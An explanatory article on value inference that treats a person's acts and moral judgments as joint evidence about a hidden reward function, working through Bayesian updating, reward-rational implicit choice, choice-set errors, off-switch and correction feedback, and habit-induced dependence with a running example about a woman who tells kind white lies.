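# Inferring a person's values jointly from what they do and what they judge right

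## Values as a hidden quantity behind acts and judgments

Value inference means working out what a person cares about from the evidence available. Economists use purchases, psychologists use questionnaires, and computer scientists use recordings of people steering a robot or rating its performance. Most methods rely on one kind of evidence. A smaller group uses both what a person does and what they judge right. These methods treat both as evidence of a single set of values that nobody can observe directly, and compute which values would best explain all of it.

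Suppose Ruth believes that lying to friends is wrong, even when the lie is kind. Every birthday a friend gives her a scarf, and Ruth says she loves it, though she has never worn one. She tells similar lies about haircuts and first novels. Someone who only watched Ruth would conclude that she puts her friends' feelings ahead of candor, while someone who only asked her would conclude the reverse. Statistics can do a lot to help one model learn from both kinds of evidence, but it is only of limited help in deciding which should count for more. Observing another twenty birthdays would show more precisely how often Ruth lies, without settling whether the lies or her disapproval of them express what she values.

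People like Ruth are common. *Parenting by Lying* (Setoh, Low and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on parents who lie to their children to influence them. In one study, about 78 percent of American parents and 98 percent of Chinese parents did so, and parents who considered themselves strongly committed to teaching that lying is wrong admitted it just as often as the rest. Setoh and colleagues call the evidence on that last point mixed, since other findings do link a parent's emphasis on honesty to the practice, and most of the research depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. Even so, the gap between what people teach and what they do seems too common for a model of human values to ignore.

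### Conduct, verdict and endorsement

Conduct is what a person does, including habits, demonstrations, and choices with real consequences. A verdict is what a person judges right or wrong, better or worse, whether in words, ratings, or praise and blame. Ruth's thank-you for the scarf is conduct, and her opinion of white lies is a verdict. If she thinks it over that night and decides she was right to spare her friend, she has given an endorsement, a verdict that a person gives, on reflection, about their own conduct or desires. She might equally decide she was a coward and withhold her endorsement.

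Some of the signals researchers collect are easy to classify as conduct or verdicts. A demonstration, in which a person performs a task so that a machine can learn from it, is conduct. Ratings and stated principles are verdicts. A comparison can be either, depending on whether the person has a stake in the result. A person who marks the better of two video clips gives a verdict, while a person who picks one of two lotteries and has to accept the outcome has acted.

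A correction is both an act and a judgment. Ruth's phone might draft a thank-you note admitting that the color doesn't suit her, and she might replace that line with one saying she loves it. Sending the edited note is an act, and the edit shows that she judged her version better than the draft. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes both readings. Some researchers treat the corrected behavior as a demonstration, while others propose treating it as a comparison in which the person prefers the new version to the old.

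Praise counts as a verdict only if the speaker means it. Ruth's "I love it" sounds like praise, but it is the act in question, and a system that treated it as a verdict would wrongly infer that she wants more scarves. Setoh and colleagues give the example of a parent who calls a child's terrible piano playing beautiful.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts the same signals by the person's intention, which may be to evaluate, to instruct or to describe, or may be absent, as with a grimace. These categories can include both acts and judgments, since a demonstration and a spoken correction both instruct. Intention matters because people who know they are teaching may behave differently from people who are just going about their lives. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls evidence from people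 who aren't trying to teach "literal". Ruth's thank-yous are literal, because she isn't trying to teach anyone what she values.

### From one observation to a belief about values

To compute with a person's values, a model represents them as a reward function, which gives each course of events a number, higher for better. One candidate for Ruth's reward function, "tact first", gives 2 to the birthday on which she lies and her friend goes home happy, and 1 to the birthday on which she tells the truth and her friend goes home hurt. Another, "candor first", swaps the numbers.

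The format is crude. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) objects that numbers of this sort record how much a person values something but not why. A woman may value a vaccination only because she wants to avoid the flu, and an observer who knew that could predict much else about her. Leaving out the reason matters little for a choice between two ways of receiving a scarf, but it may be a significant loss when describing a whole life.

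Nobody can read the reward function off Ruth, so the model works backward from what she does. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate before the evidence comes in. It then needs a likelihood for each candidate: the probability that the model gives to the observed evidence if that reward function were the true one. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines the two:

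P(r | e) = P(e | r) × P(r) / P(e)

Here r is a candidate reward function, e is the evidence, P(r) is the prior and P(e | r) is the likelihood. P(e) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities sum to 1. The posterior, P(r | e), is the probability of the candidate given the evidence.

Suppose an observer thinks Ruth is equally likely to put tact first or candor first, and then sees her lie on one birthday. The observer assumes that a tact-first Ruth would lie on 80 percent of such occasions, and that a candor-first Ruth would lie on perhaps 30 percent, when she was tired or caught off guard. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for tact first and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for candor first. The posterior probability of tact first is therefore 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 73 percent.

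The inputs are harder to settle than the arithmetic. If honesty about presents is so awkward that even a candor-first person would lie 70 percent of the time, the same birthday yields 0.40 / 0.75, or 53 percent, which is barely different from where the observer began. Ruth did the same thing in both calculations, and only the assumption about how candid people behave under social pressure changed.

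The observer uses the same formula for judgments, and must estimate how often someone who puts tact first would still call white lies wrong.

### What each source misses when used alone

A person's past behavior covers few situations. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had to run away from one, so no record of past behavior could show that dislike. The same is true of people's attitudes toward new technologies and catastrophes that have never happened.

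Conduct also mixes values with belief, habit and cost. In another of de Font-Reaulx's examples a shopper named Ben takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can holds tuna. Ruth may lie because she prizes tact, because she has always done it, or because the truth would ruin the evening. And the price of honesty varies a great deal with the subject. According to YouGov's *Americans are most likely to level with their friends*, 66 percent of the public would tell a friend who drinks too much, and only 20 percent would tell a friend who gives bad presents. An observer who saw nothing of these people but their birthdays would badly underrate their honesty. (These are forecasts that people made about themselves, so even here the evidence about conduct arrives as words.)

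Judgments cover more situations than acts do, since a person can judge cases involving scorpions or catastrophes without encountering either. But a person gives up little by making a judgment. Ruth loses nothing by condemning white lies, though she would lose something if she stopped telling them.

A person's judgment may also be vague. Associated Press' *Lying is always wrong, most of the time* describes a 2006 poll of 1,000 adults in which 52 percent said that lying was never justified and 65 percent said it was sometimes OK to lie to avoid hurting someone's feelings. Those figures add up to 117 percent, so at least 17 percent of the sample must have given both answers. They may have contradicted themselves, or they may have taken "lying" in the first question to mean only serious lies. Pew Research Center's *Agree With George Washington* describes a survey that asked specifically about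 lying to spare someone's feelings. In that survey, 43 percent of Americans called such lying morally wrong, so their judgment is at least clear about cases like Ruth's.

An experiment can measure how much each source loses, at least in a narrow domain. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) did this for gambles. Each of 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions telling an AI system how to choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. Given only the earlier choices, a language model correctly predicted 74 percent of the later ones. Given only the written instructions, the same model predicted 71 percent. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions.

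When Ellis and Huang had an AI system write the instructions instead, the predictions were about as good as those from choices, which suggests that participants mainly struggled to put their preferences into words. Although choices worked better on average, about a quarter of participants communicated better through their instructions. Participants had little idea which method suited them, and when they had to pick one, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

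The three-point gap is modest, and the test favored conduct because it also used conduct as the standard. The match rate could not show whether people would stand by their later choices on reflection. Lotteries also involve no moral question, and people have less reason to flatter themselves about their taste for risk than about their honesty.

*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) studies a situation closer to Ruth's. Participants choose among policies and explain their choices, and the two sometimes suggest different values. For example, a choice may suggest a concern for sustainability while the explanation mentions only economic efficiency. Estimates of participants' values improved when the method addressed these conflicts. This is some reason to think that disagreement between choices and explanations carries information, which a model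 loses if it discards either source.

### How the field came to use both

Technical work on inferring values began with behavior. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect as much reward as it can from a reward function supplied in advance. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the reverse problem of recovering the reward function from behavior assumed to be optimal. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behavior, a problem they called degeneracy. For example, a function that gives zero reward to everything fits any behavior, since no act then does worse than another. To choose among the candidates, they used heuristics that favor reward functions under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

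Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated an expert's actions as evidence and used Bayes' rule to compute a posterior over reward functions instead of a single answer. Their model allows the expert to make mistakes. Actions that lead to higher long-run reward are more probable, and a separate number sets how much confidence to place in the expert's ability to choose well. On randomly generated problems, their estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, though the experts in that comparison were computer programs.

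Ten years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used people's judgments as the evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but not necessarily demonstrate, such as controlling a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. They showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. They also assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the right answer is.

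One line of work used a hidden reward function to explain people's acts, and another used one to explain their judgments. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating both as choices that a person makes, more or less reliably, according to a single reward function. These choices include a demonstration, a comparison, a push to a robot's arm and a spoken instruction.

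Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, have since trained reward models on six kinds of signal, including ratings, demonstrations, corrections and descriptions, in ten simulated environments. They generated all six from rewards they already knew, so although their simulated teachers could make mistakes, none of them was like Ruth, who does one thing year after year and sincerely judges another right.

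## Turning acts, corrections and statements into choices

Ruth's thank-you is easy to think of as a choice, since she could have told her friend the truth, but her opinion of white lies is less obviously one. Reward-rational implicit choice, which Jeon and colleagues proposed, treats both as choices and uses the same formula for their likelihood. The choice is called implicit because people rarely see a list of their options and often aren't thinking about what their choice reveals.

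### The formula

The observer has to supply two things. One is a choice set: the options from which, on the observer's assumption, the person chose. The other is a grounding, the rule that translates a word, gesture or button press into the courses of events it stands for. Without a grounding, a reward function has no number for a sentence. The probability that the person picks option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

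Here r is a candidate reward function, ψ(c) is the course of events that c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option could stand for several courses of events, the formula uses their average reward. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how reliably the person's choices follow the reward function. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the formula is often shortened to P(c | r) ∝ exp(β · r(ψ(c))), where ∝ means "is proportional to".

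In the birthday calculation, the observer guessed how often each kind of Ruth would lie. The formula derives these probabilities from the rewards. "Tact first" assigns a reward of 2 to the lie and 1 to the truth, and "candor first" swaps them. With β at 1, a tact-first Ruth lies with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 73 percent, and a candor-first Ruth lies 27 percent of the time. Raising β to 3 changes the figures to 95 and 5 percent, so one lie becomes strong evidence that Ruth puts tact first. At β = 0 both Ruths lie half the time, so her choice gives no evidence about which kind she is.

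The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to every reward leaves them unchanged. This will be a problem when Ruth calls something wrong.

Jeon and colleagues justify this formula by starting from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough instead of hunting for the best. They assume only that, on average, the person's reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Many patterns of behavior have the same shortfall. Suppose a Ruth who puts tact first can lie (reward 2), dodge the question (1.5) or tell the truth (1), and falls short by 0.25 on average. She might lie half the time and dodge the other half, or lie three times in four and otherwise tell the truth.

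Jeon and colleagues choose the pattern with maximum entropy, which spreads the probabilities as evenly as the average allows, to avoid assuming anything more about Ruth. By a standard result, this pattern always has the exponential form above, with exactly one value of β for each ε. For Ruth, β is about 1.7, which means she lies roughly three times in five, dodges about a quarter of the time and otherwise tells the truth. As ε shrinks to zero, β grows without limit. If she does no better than picking at random, β is 0, and if she does worse, it is negative.

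This justifies using the formula to describe someone when the observer knows only their average shortfall. It doesn't show that people err this way. One reviewer of Jeon and colleagues' paper asked how well the formula fits experimental data, since everything else depends on it.

### Six kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues illustrate their recipe with a robot that has to cross a room containing a rug. The table lists the two ingredients for six kinds of feedback.

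| Feedback | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two paths on show | The path itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have demonstrated | The path itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given at that moment | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Press the button or leave it alone | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still. Leaving it: the robot's whole planned path |
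| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person might have given | An equal mix of all the paths that comply |
| Reward or punishment | Reward or punish | Reward: the path the robot took. Punishment: the path the person expected |

A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal gives no information about whether the goal matters. A demonstration gives more information because it ranks the chosen path above every alternative, including paths that stop short or cross the edge of the rug. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how far different kinds of feedback narrow down the possible reward functions. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed them most and emergency stops least, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more than demonstrations did. A flawless demonstration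 ranks the best path above the others but doesn't rank those others, whereas a comparison can rank any two paths.

A correction can be read as a choice in two ways. When someone pushes a robot's arm, Jeon and colleagues keep the ends of the path fixed and spread the push smoothly along the rest, assuming the person wanted to move more than one point. They also allow a simpler reading, in which the person compares the old path with the new one. The reading matters for Ruth's edited thank-you note because the lines she left alone are evidence only if she was choosing among all possible edits, not just between the old note and the new one.

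Switching a robot off seems to reveal little about a person's values unless the observer considers the alternative, which was to leave it running. Since the person chose to stop it, whatever it was about to do must have looked worse than standing still. This reading explains the stop by what the robot would have done next, whereas *MAVRL* (2026) simulates stops with a model in which the chance of a stop at each moment depends on accumulated regret, meaning the reward already lost through poor behavior. Someone might press the button because the robot has already made a mess on the rug or because it is about to make one, and the observer should learn something different in each case.

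Interpreting reward and punishment requires an estimate of what the person expected, because people don't use them simply to grade behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from an electric shock to praise and treats.

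In that third round, the same opening step earned praise or a scolding depending on what the dog had done before. The formerly bad dogs got an average of +9.8, the good dogs −10.8 and the alright dogs −18.3, though the difference between the last two wasn't significant.

MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse it is than what the learner currently does. This fits the feedback people gave the bad dogs well. But when an alright dog repeats its usual route, the advantage is zero, and people still punished it. They can't have based their expectations only on what the dog had done before. Perhaps they wanted it to improve, or were also comparing it with a good dog.

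### What a speaker could have said

A robot told "Do not go into the water" can obey by never moving. Most people would think it had missed the point, since someone who wanted it to stay put would have said so. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic, meaning that the listener interprets words in light of what else the speaker could have said. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "some of the apples are red", from which listeners conclude that not all of them are.

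The choice formula produces this inference without any special rule for language. Suppose the robot can take a dry path to its destination, wade there or stand still. One candidate reward function gives 4 to the dry path, another gives 4 to standing still, and each gives 0 to the other two options. The person could say "do not go into the water", which allows the dry path and standing still, or "stay where you are", which allows only standing still.

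With β at 1, a person who wants the delivery chooses the warning about water 88 percent of the time, because complying with it earns 2 on average and staying put earns 0. A person who wants stillness chooses it only 12 percent of the time. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the warning makes it 88 percent probable that the robot should move. Without "stay where you are" in the choice set, the warning would have had probability 1 under either goal, and the robot would have learned nothing from it.

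Jeon and colleagues show that their treatment of language is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of pragmatic inference in which a listener reasons about a speaker who picks words for their effect. The weakness of their treatment is that it represents a statement as an equal mix of the paths that comply with it. Another reviewer of the paper objected that "prefer to avoid water" makes some paths better than others rather than dividing them into permitted and forbidden. Jeon and colleagues allow for other mixtures, but then somebody has to decide how much weight a statement gives each path.

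### "That was wrong", blame and principles

None of the six kinds of feedback is a moral verdict. The recipe can be applied to moral verdicts too, but only after some decisions that are easy to make without noticing.

The grounding an observer chooses for a statement can determine whether the observer learns anything from it. Suppose Ruth's brother Daniel tells a friend that he loves a hideous scarf, and Ruth later says, "That was wrong." She doesn't say whether he should have told the blunt truth or dodged with "how thoughtful of you". The observer thinks Ruth is equally likely to be blunt or gentle. A blunt Ruth values the truth at 3, the dodge at 2 and the lie at 1, while a gentle Ruth values the dodge at 3, the lie at 2 and the truth at 1. If she means that Daniel should have told the truth, the formula with β at 1 raises the probability that she is blunt from 50 to 77 percent. If she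 means that he should have dodged, the probability stays at 50 percent, because both Ruths prefer the dodge to the lie by the same margin.

An act can also be worse than an alternative without being wrong. Daniel could have bought his friend a nicer birthday present, but nobody would call the one he gave wrong. A reward function cannot mark this difference by itself, because its numbers have no natural zero. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put it, "Rewards need a reference point." To represent wrongness, the observer must add a threshold below which acts count as wrong, and decide whether Ruth sets it at the best thing Daniel could have done or at the least she would accept from a decent friend.

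Asking for scores doesn't solve the problem. To simulate ratings from 1 to 10, Metz and colleagues divide the range of returns in a sample of behavior into ten equal bands, then rate each new piece of behavior by the band its return falls into. A 3 therefore means that the behavior is poor compared with that sample.

The dog experiment adds expectations as a factor. Suppose Daniel usually flatters everybody but dodges once instead, and Ruth says "good for you". An observer who interprets her praise relative to Daniel's usual behavior learns that she prefers dodging to lying, but would wrongly conclude that she thinks nothing is better than dodging if they used perfect conduct as the standard.

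Blame is harder still to model, because it affects the person who receives it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, model an authority who can punish harshly, mildly or not at all. They use the same exponential formula, but the reward has three parts: how well the punishment fits the wrongness of the act, how much it hurts the target, and what the authority personally gains or loses. The authority's motives determine how much each part counts. An observer who sees the punishment has to infer both the wrongness of the act and the authority's motives together.

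They tested this on 358 people with stories about invented acts such as "daxing", so that nobody had an opinion beforehand. If the story described the authority as caring about justice, punishment made participants think the act considerably more wrong. If it described the authority as not much concerned with fairness, the effect fell by nearly half. On stories not used to fit the model, its predicted changes in judged wrongness correlated at 0.93 with the real ones. This is good evidence that people interpret blame as a choice with mixed motives, but not that blamers choose that way, and Radkani and colleagues note that observers may be wrong about the authority. This matters for value inference because if Ruth and Daniel are in the middle of a quarrel, her blame may come from the quarrel and have little to do with scarves.

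A principle such as "lying to friends is wrong, even when the lie is kind" covers thousands of cases, most of which Ruth has never considered. Read literally, it would fit Metz and colleagues' descriptive feedback, which assigns a value to a whole class of situations at once. Inverse reward design is a more cautious approach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to meet only grass, dirt and its target, but the robot then meets lava. Alice's function doesn't give lava a sensible value, and a robot that takes the function at face value may drive straight in.

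Their remedy is to treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants. The choice set contains all the reward functions she might have written, and each one stands for the behavior it would produce in the places she had in mind. She probably wrote a function that works well there. Since those places had no lava, functions that penalize lava and functions that ignore it explain her choice equally well, so the robot remains uncertain about lava. In simulation, a robot that combined this uncertainty with planning for the worst case avoided lava far more often than one that took the written function literally. It would also avoid a pot of gold Alice hadn't anticipated, because it would be uncertain about the gold's value too and would plan for the worst.

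Ruth may not have considered a case like a friend with dementia who keeps asking when her late husband will be home. If Ruth was thinking only of lies about scarves and haircuts, her principle is no evidence that she would insist on the truth here. But she could have said just "lying to friends is wrong", so an observer who considers that shorter sentence as an alternative should conclude that she had kind lies in mind and meant to include them. The observer still doesn't know which of these lies she pictured, and the method needs that list of cases as an input.

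### Options the person never saw

A robot can also misread a person's actions if it is wrong about the choice set. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because he notices only its flashy wrapping and misses a cheaper, bigger packet nearby. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

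A person can overlook an honest option in the same way. Suppose Owen, who puts candor before tact, can think of only two responses to a bad present: saying he loves it or staring at it in silence. It doesn't occur to him to tell the truth politely. Suppose also that a candor-first person scores the truth 2, the lie 1 and silence 0, while a tact-first person swaps the first two scores. Owen lies. An observer who wrongly assumes he chose lying over telling the truth will put the probability that he is tact-first at 73 percent. An observer who knows his real options will put it at 55 percent, because both kinds of person usually lie when the only alternative is silence.

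Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong choice set by simulating people who demonstrated routes across small maps containing lava. They gave the robot a different choice set from the person's and measured how much reward it lost compared with a robot that had the right set. The typical loss was zero, since most errors were too small to change the robot's route. The mean loss was much higher, at 2.06, when the person's set lacked the best option and each set contained at least one option missing from the other. One such case reached 24.7. In the worst case, the person chose the least bad of several poor routes, but that route was the worst in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route through a lot of lava.

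Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a large assumed choice set. When the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus the best option, which the person's set lacked, the mean loss was only 0.23. This advice would not help with Owen. If the observer adds silence to the list but leaves the truth on it, the estimate stays at 73 percent, because the error comes from crediting him with an option he never had. His behavior would not reveal the mistake either, since lying is on every list. They also propose checking the choice set with the person, which here means asking Owen whether telling the truth had occurred to him.

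Sometimes a missing option is itself a sign of what someone values. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes vegans who never have to reject animal products because eating them doesn't occur to them. The article draws on the philosopher Iris Murdoch, who held that people can choose only within the world they can see, and that seeing it clearly takes moral effort. The choice formula handles such people badly because the only member of a choice set has probability 1 under every reward function, so the posterior doesn't move. A woman so honest that lying never occurred to her would provide no evidence of her honesty. To infer her honesty, the observer would have to model how she came to see the options she sees, which the recipe leaves out.

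### Which kind of feedback, and what silence means

A person who can give several kinds of feedback also chooses among them. Jeon and colleagues call this the meta-choice and model it with the same formula, so the probability of using a kind of feedback rises with the average reward it would bring. A separate coefficient, β₀, measures how well the person makes this choice.

One experiment tested this idea on a grid where a robot heads for a goal near some lava, and a simulated person can either correct its path or switch it off. On one map, every available correction runs through lava, so switching the robot off is best. A robot that accounts for the meta-choice between correcting and switching off infers from being switched off that lava is bad, with more certainty than a robot that considers only whether the person pressed the off switch. On another map, correcting is best, and the robot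 infers from not being switched off that reaching the goal matters. In both cases, the extra inference led to better behavior on new maps, and the benefit grew with β₀.

The benefit depends on people choosing their feedback this way. When the simulated person picked a kind of feedback at random (β₀ = 0) and the robot assumed otherwise, its beliefs became badly wrong and it behaved worse. If the robot got β₀ somewhat wrong, this did little harm as long as the person chose with some skill. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise dropping the assumption for people who choose poorly. Real people might also press the off switch because that is easiest. A reviewer objected that the model left out the effort of giving feedback, and Jeon and colleagues note that the formula could include it.

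The trouble of intervening matters most when the only feedback is that a person did nothing. In the off-switch model, a person who leaves the button alone chooses whatever the robot does next. By the same logic, if Ruth hears Daniel lie and says nothing, she has chosen his lie over the scene she would cause by objecting. But she may have stayed silent because she dislikes scenes, not because she places little value on honesty.

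How much an observer can learn from her silence depends on how likely she would be to speak up if she disapproved. Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that she considers the lie wrong or fine, and that she would object to a lie she thought fine only 2 percent of the time. If she objects to about 90 percent of the things she thinks wrong, her silence lowers the probability that she disapproves from 50 to 9 percent. If objecting is so awkward that she does it only 30 percent of the time, the probability falls only to 42 percent. If she didn't hear Daniel, it should stay at 50 percent.

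The meaning of silence also depends on who is silent. Radkani and colleagues found that participants learned more about an act from an authority's inaction when the authority was a rival of the person who did it, because a rival would have welcomed an excuse to punish. When participants already knew the act was wrong, they took inaction as a sign of favoritism instead. Silence also becomes weaker evidence over time. In MacGlashan and colleagues' model, trainers give less feedback as behavior comes to match what they expect, so Ruth's silence about the twentieth lie is weaker evidence of approval than her silence about the first.

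## Combining the evidence in one calculation

Once an observer has turned Ruth's acts and opinions into choices, combining them takes one multiplication. Jeon and colleagues write the probability of n observations, c₁ to cₙ, as

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = Π exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ · r(ψᵢ(c)))

Each fraction is the choice formula for one observation, and Π means that all n of them are multiplied together. Each observation has its own choice set, grounding and β, so a thank-you, an edited note and an opinion can all go into the same product, as long as they share the reward function r. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, as it did for a single birthday.

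In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a robot arm has to move efficiently while keeping a suitable distance from a person and a table. They start with 1,371 candidate reward functions. A hand-written reward function that works in two settings rules out many of these, but some of the remaining candidates would still produce bad paths in other settings. An improved path rules out more, and one comparison then leaves only candidates that give the right path in all four settings tested.

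That example assumes error-free choices, so it eliminates any candidate that ranks a rejected option above the chosen one. For Ruth, this would leave no candidates, because her first lie would eliminate "candor first" and her first criticism of lying would eliminate "tact first". With a finite β, a candidate can survive some evidence against it.

The multiplication also requires the observations to be conditionally independent given the reward function. If the observer already knew what Ruth values, learning that she lied on Monday would not help predict whether she will lie on Tuesday. Jeon and colleagues consider this assumption natural when a researcher asks for one kind of feedback at a time, but not when people choose which kind to give. It is a much stronger assumption when the observations come from someone's everyday life.

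### Ruth's lies and verdicts, added up

Suppose one number, w, describes Ruth's values. It is +1 if honesty matters more to her than ease and −1 if ease matters more. Every observation is a choice between an honest option and an easy one, and

P(honest option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βw))

This is the choice formula for two options whose rewards differ by w, so with β at 1, either kind of Ruth again picks the option she values more 73 percent of the time.

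The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that w is +1 divided by the probability that it is −1. Log-odds of zero mean the two values are equally likely. An honest choice has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β)) if w is +1 and 1 / (1 + exp(β)) if w is −1. The ratio of these probabilities is exp(β), so each honest choice adds β to the log-odds. By the same reasoning, each easy choice subtracts β.

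The observer starts with log-odds of zero and sees Ruth lie six times and tell the truth twice. On three other occasions she says the honest option would be right. With β at 1 throughout, the log-odds become −6 + 2 + 3 = −1, and the probability that honesty matters more to her is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 0.27.

The eleven observations together give a probability of 0.27, the same as the observer would have reached after seeing one lie and nothing else. But Ruth's conduct alone gives 0.02, and her verdicts alone give 0.95. Someone who keeps only the final number can't tell that her acts and opinions disagree.

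The result also depends on how much of each kind of evidence the observer happens to collect. With ten times as much conduct (sixty lies and twenty truths), the log-odds fall to −60 + 20 + 3 = −37. The probability that honesty matters more is then less than one in ten million billion, and Ruth's three verdicts make no practical difference. A larger β for verdicts would restore some of their influence, but the observer would need a reason to think verdicts are that reliable.

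In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) keep each source's influence proportional to its size. They reason that with 1,000 comparisons and one demonstration, fitting the comparisons well probably matters more. This makes sense if each comparison supplies new information. But Ruth's phone could record her conduct all day, while she gives a verdict only when someone asks for one or she feels strongly enough to offer it. The ratio of acts to verdicts would then mostly reflect how the observer gathered the data.

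### Habits and slogans

Ruth's six lies may be only one piece of evidence, because she may have decided years ago to praise every present and not thought about it since. Her three verdicts may likewise be one slogan, "honesty is the best policy", repeated to three people. The table shows what happens if the observer counts a repeated decision or slogan only once.

| How the observer counts | Log-odds | Probability that honesty matters more |
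|---|---|---|
| Every lie and every verdict separately | −1 | 0.27 |
| The six lies as one decision | +4 | 0.98 |
| The three verdicts as one slogan | −3 | 0.05 |
| The lies as one decision and the verdicts as one slogan | +2 | 0.88 |

Ruth's words and deeds are the same in every row, but the estimate ranges from 0.05 to 0.98 depending on which observations we judge to repeat one another.

A habit can also be partial. Suppose that on 80 percent of birthdays Ruth does whatever she did last time, and on the rest she makes a new choice. If she lied last time, she will lie again with probability 0.95 if ease matters more to her and 0.85 if honesty does. Another lie shifts the log-odds by only about 0.1, because she would probably have told it either way. Sixty lies in a row shift them by about 7 instead of 60.

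But if Ruth breaks the habit and tells the truth, the log-odds rise by the full 1. She can only have done so by choosing afresh that day, so her honesty is as informative as it would have been without the habit. A model that assumes independence wrongly gives every birthday the same weight.

Data can help reveal such dependence. If Ruth chose afresh every time, her truths would be scattered among her lies, whereas a habit would produce long runs of one or the other. An observer could also check whether she lies to everybody or only to the friend with the scarves. For verdicts, the observer could ask about cases that a slogan doesn't settle, since separate answers about a scarf, a haircut and a friend with dementia are less likely to be one opinion repeated.

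### Choices that make sense only together

Repetition makes an observer overconfident, but other kinds of dependence can lead the observer to a wrong conclusion. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), two robot arms carried a full grocery bag toward the wrong side of a table. Nine participants had to redirect the arms without squeezing or stretching the bag, but could push only one arm at a time. Their best option was to push one arm toward the goal, which deformed the bag slightly, and then push the other to restore its shape.

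A robot that treats each corrective push as independent takes the first one as evidence that the person doesn't mind crushed groceries. With three candidate reward functions to choose from, this method identified the right one 31 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Using only the final path raised accuracy to 53 percent, and modeling the whole sequence raised it to 82 percent. More corrections didn't help the independent method. Sometimes it rated the right candidate most likely at first, then favored a wrong one as the pushes accumulated.

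To model the sequence of pushes, Li and colleagues add up the rewards of the paths that each push produces, giving earlier paths less weight, and subtract the person's effort. They then compare this total with the best total possible from any sequence of pushes under the same candidate, so a push that looks bad on its own can still be part of a good plan.

The same thing can happen with Ruth. In front of a dozen guests she says she loves the scarf, and the next morning phones her friend and gently admits it isn't her color. An observer who counts the lie and the truth separately learns nothing, because they cancel out. Together they suggest that she cares about honesty but won't embarrass a friend in public, which neither value of w can represent.

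Dependence also arises when someone explains an act. If Ruth says, "I only told her that because she'd had an awful week," her words help the observer interpret the lie. Counting them as a separate vote for lying would count that evening twice. A model can avoid this by making the probability of the words depend on the act:

P(act, words | r) = P(act | r) × P(words | act, r)

This equation holds whether or not the words and the act are independent. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to people who correct a machine while talking to it. In the paper's driving simulator, a person might turn the wheel near some roadworks and say, "Stay away from the cones!" The turn alone could mean that the driver wants to avoid the cones, change lanes or drive closer to a puddle. A language model uses the words and the effect of the turn to estimate which features the driver has in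 mind, how much their weights should change, and how confident it is. The words dominate the update when the model's confidence is high, and the turn counts for more as that confidence falls.

With 15 non-expert drivers, combining steering and words recovered the intended reward function more accurately than using either alone. In simulations, and in a pilot with 12 expert users of a robot arm, words alone did about as well as the combination. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest that steering added more for the non-experts because they often said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond directly to any feature in the car's reward function.

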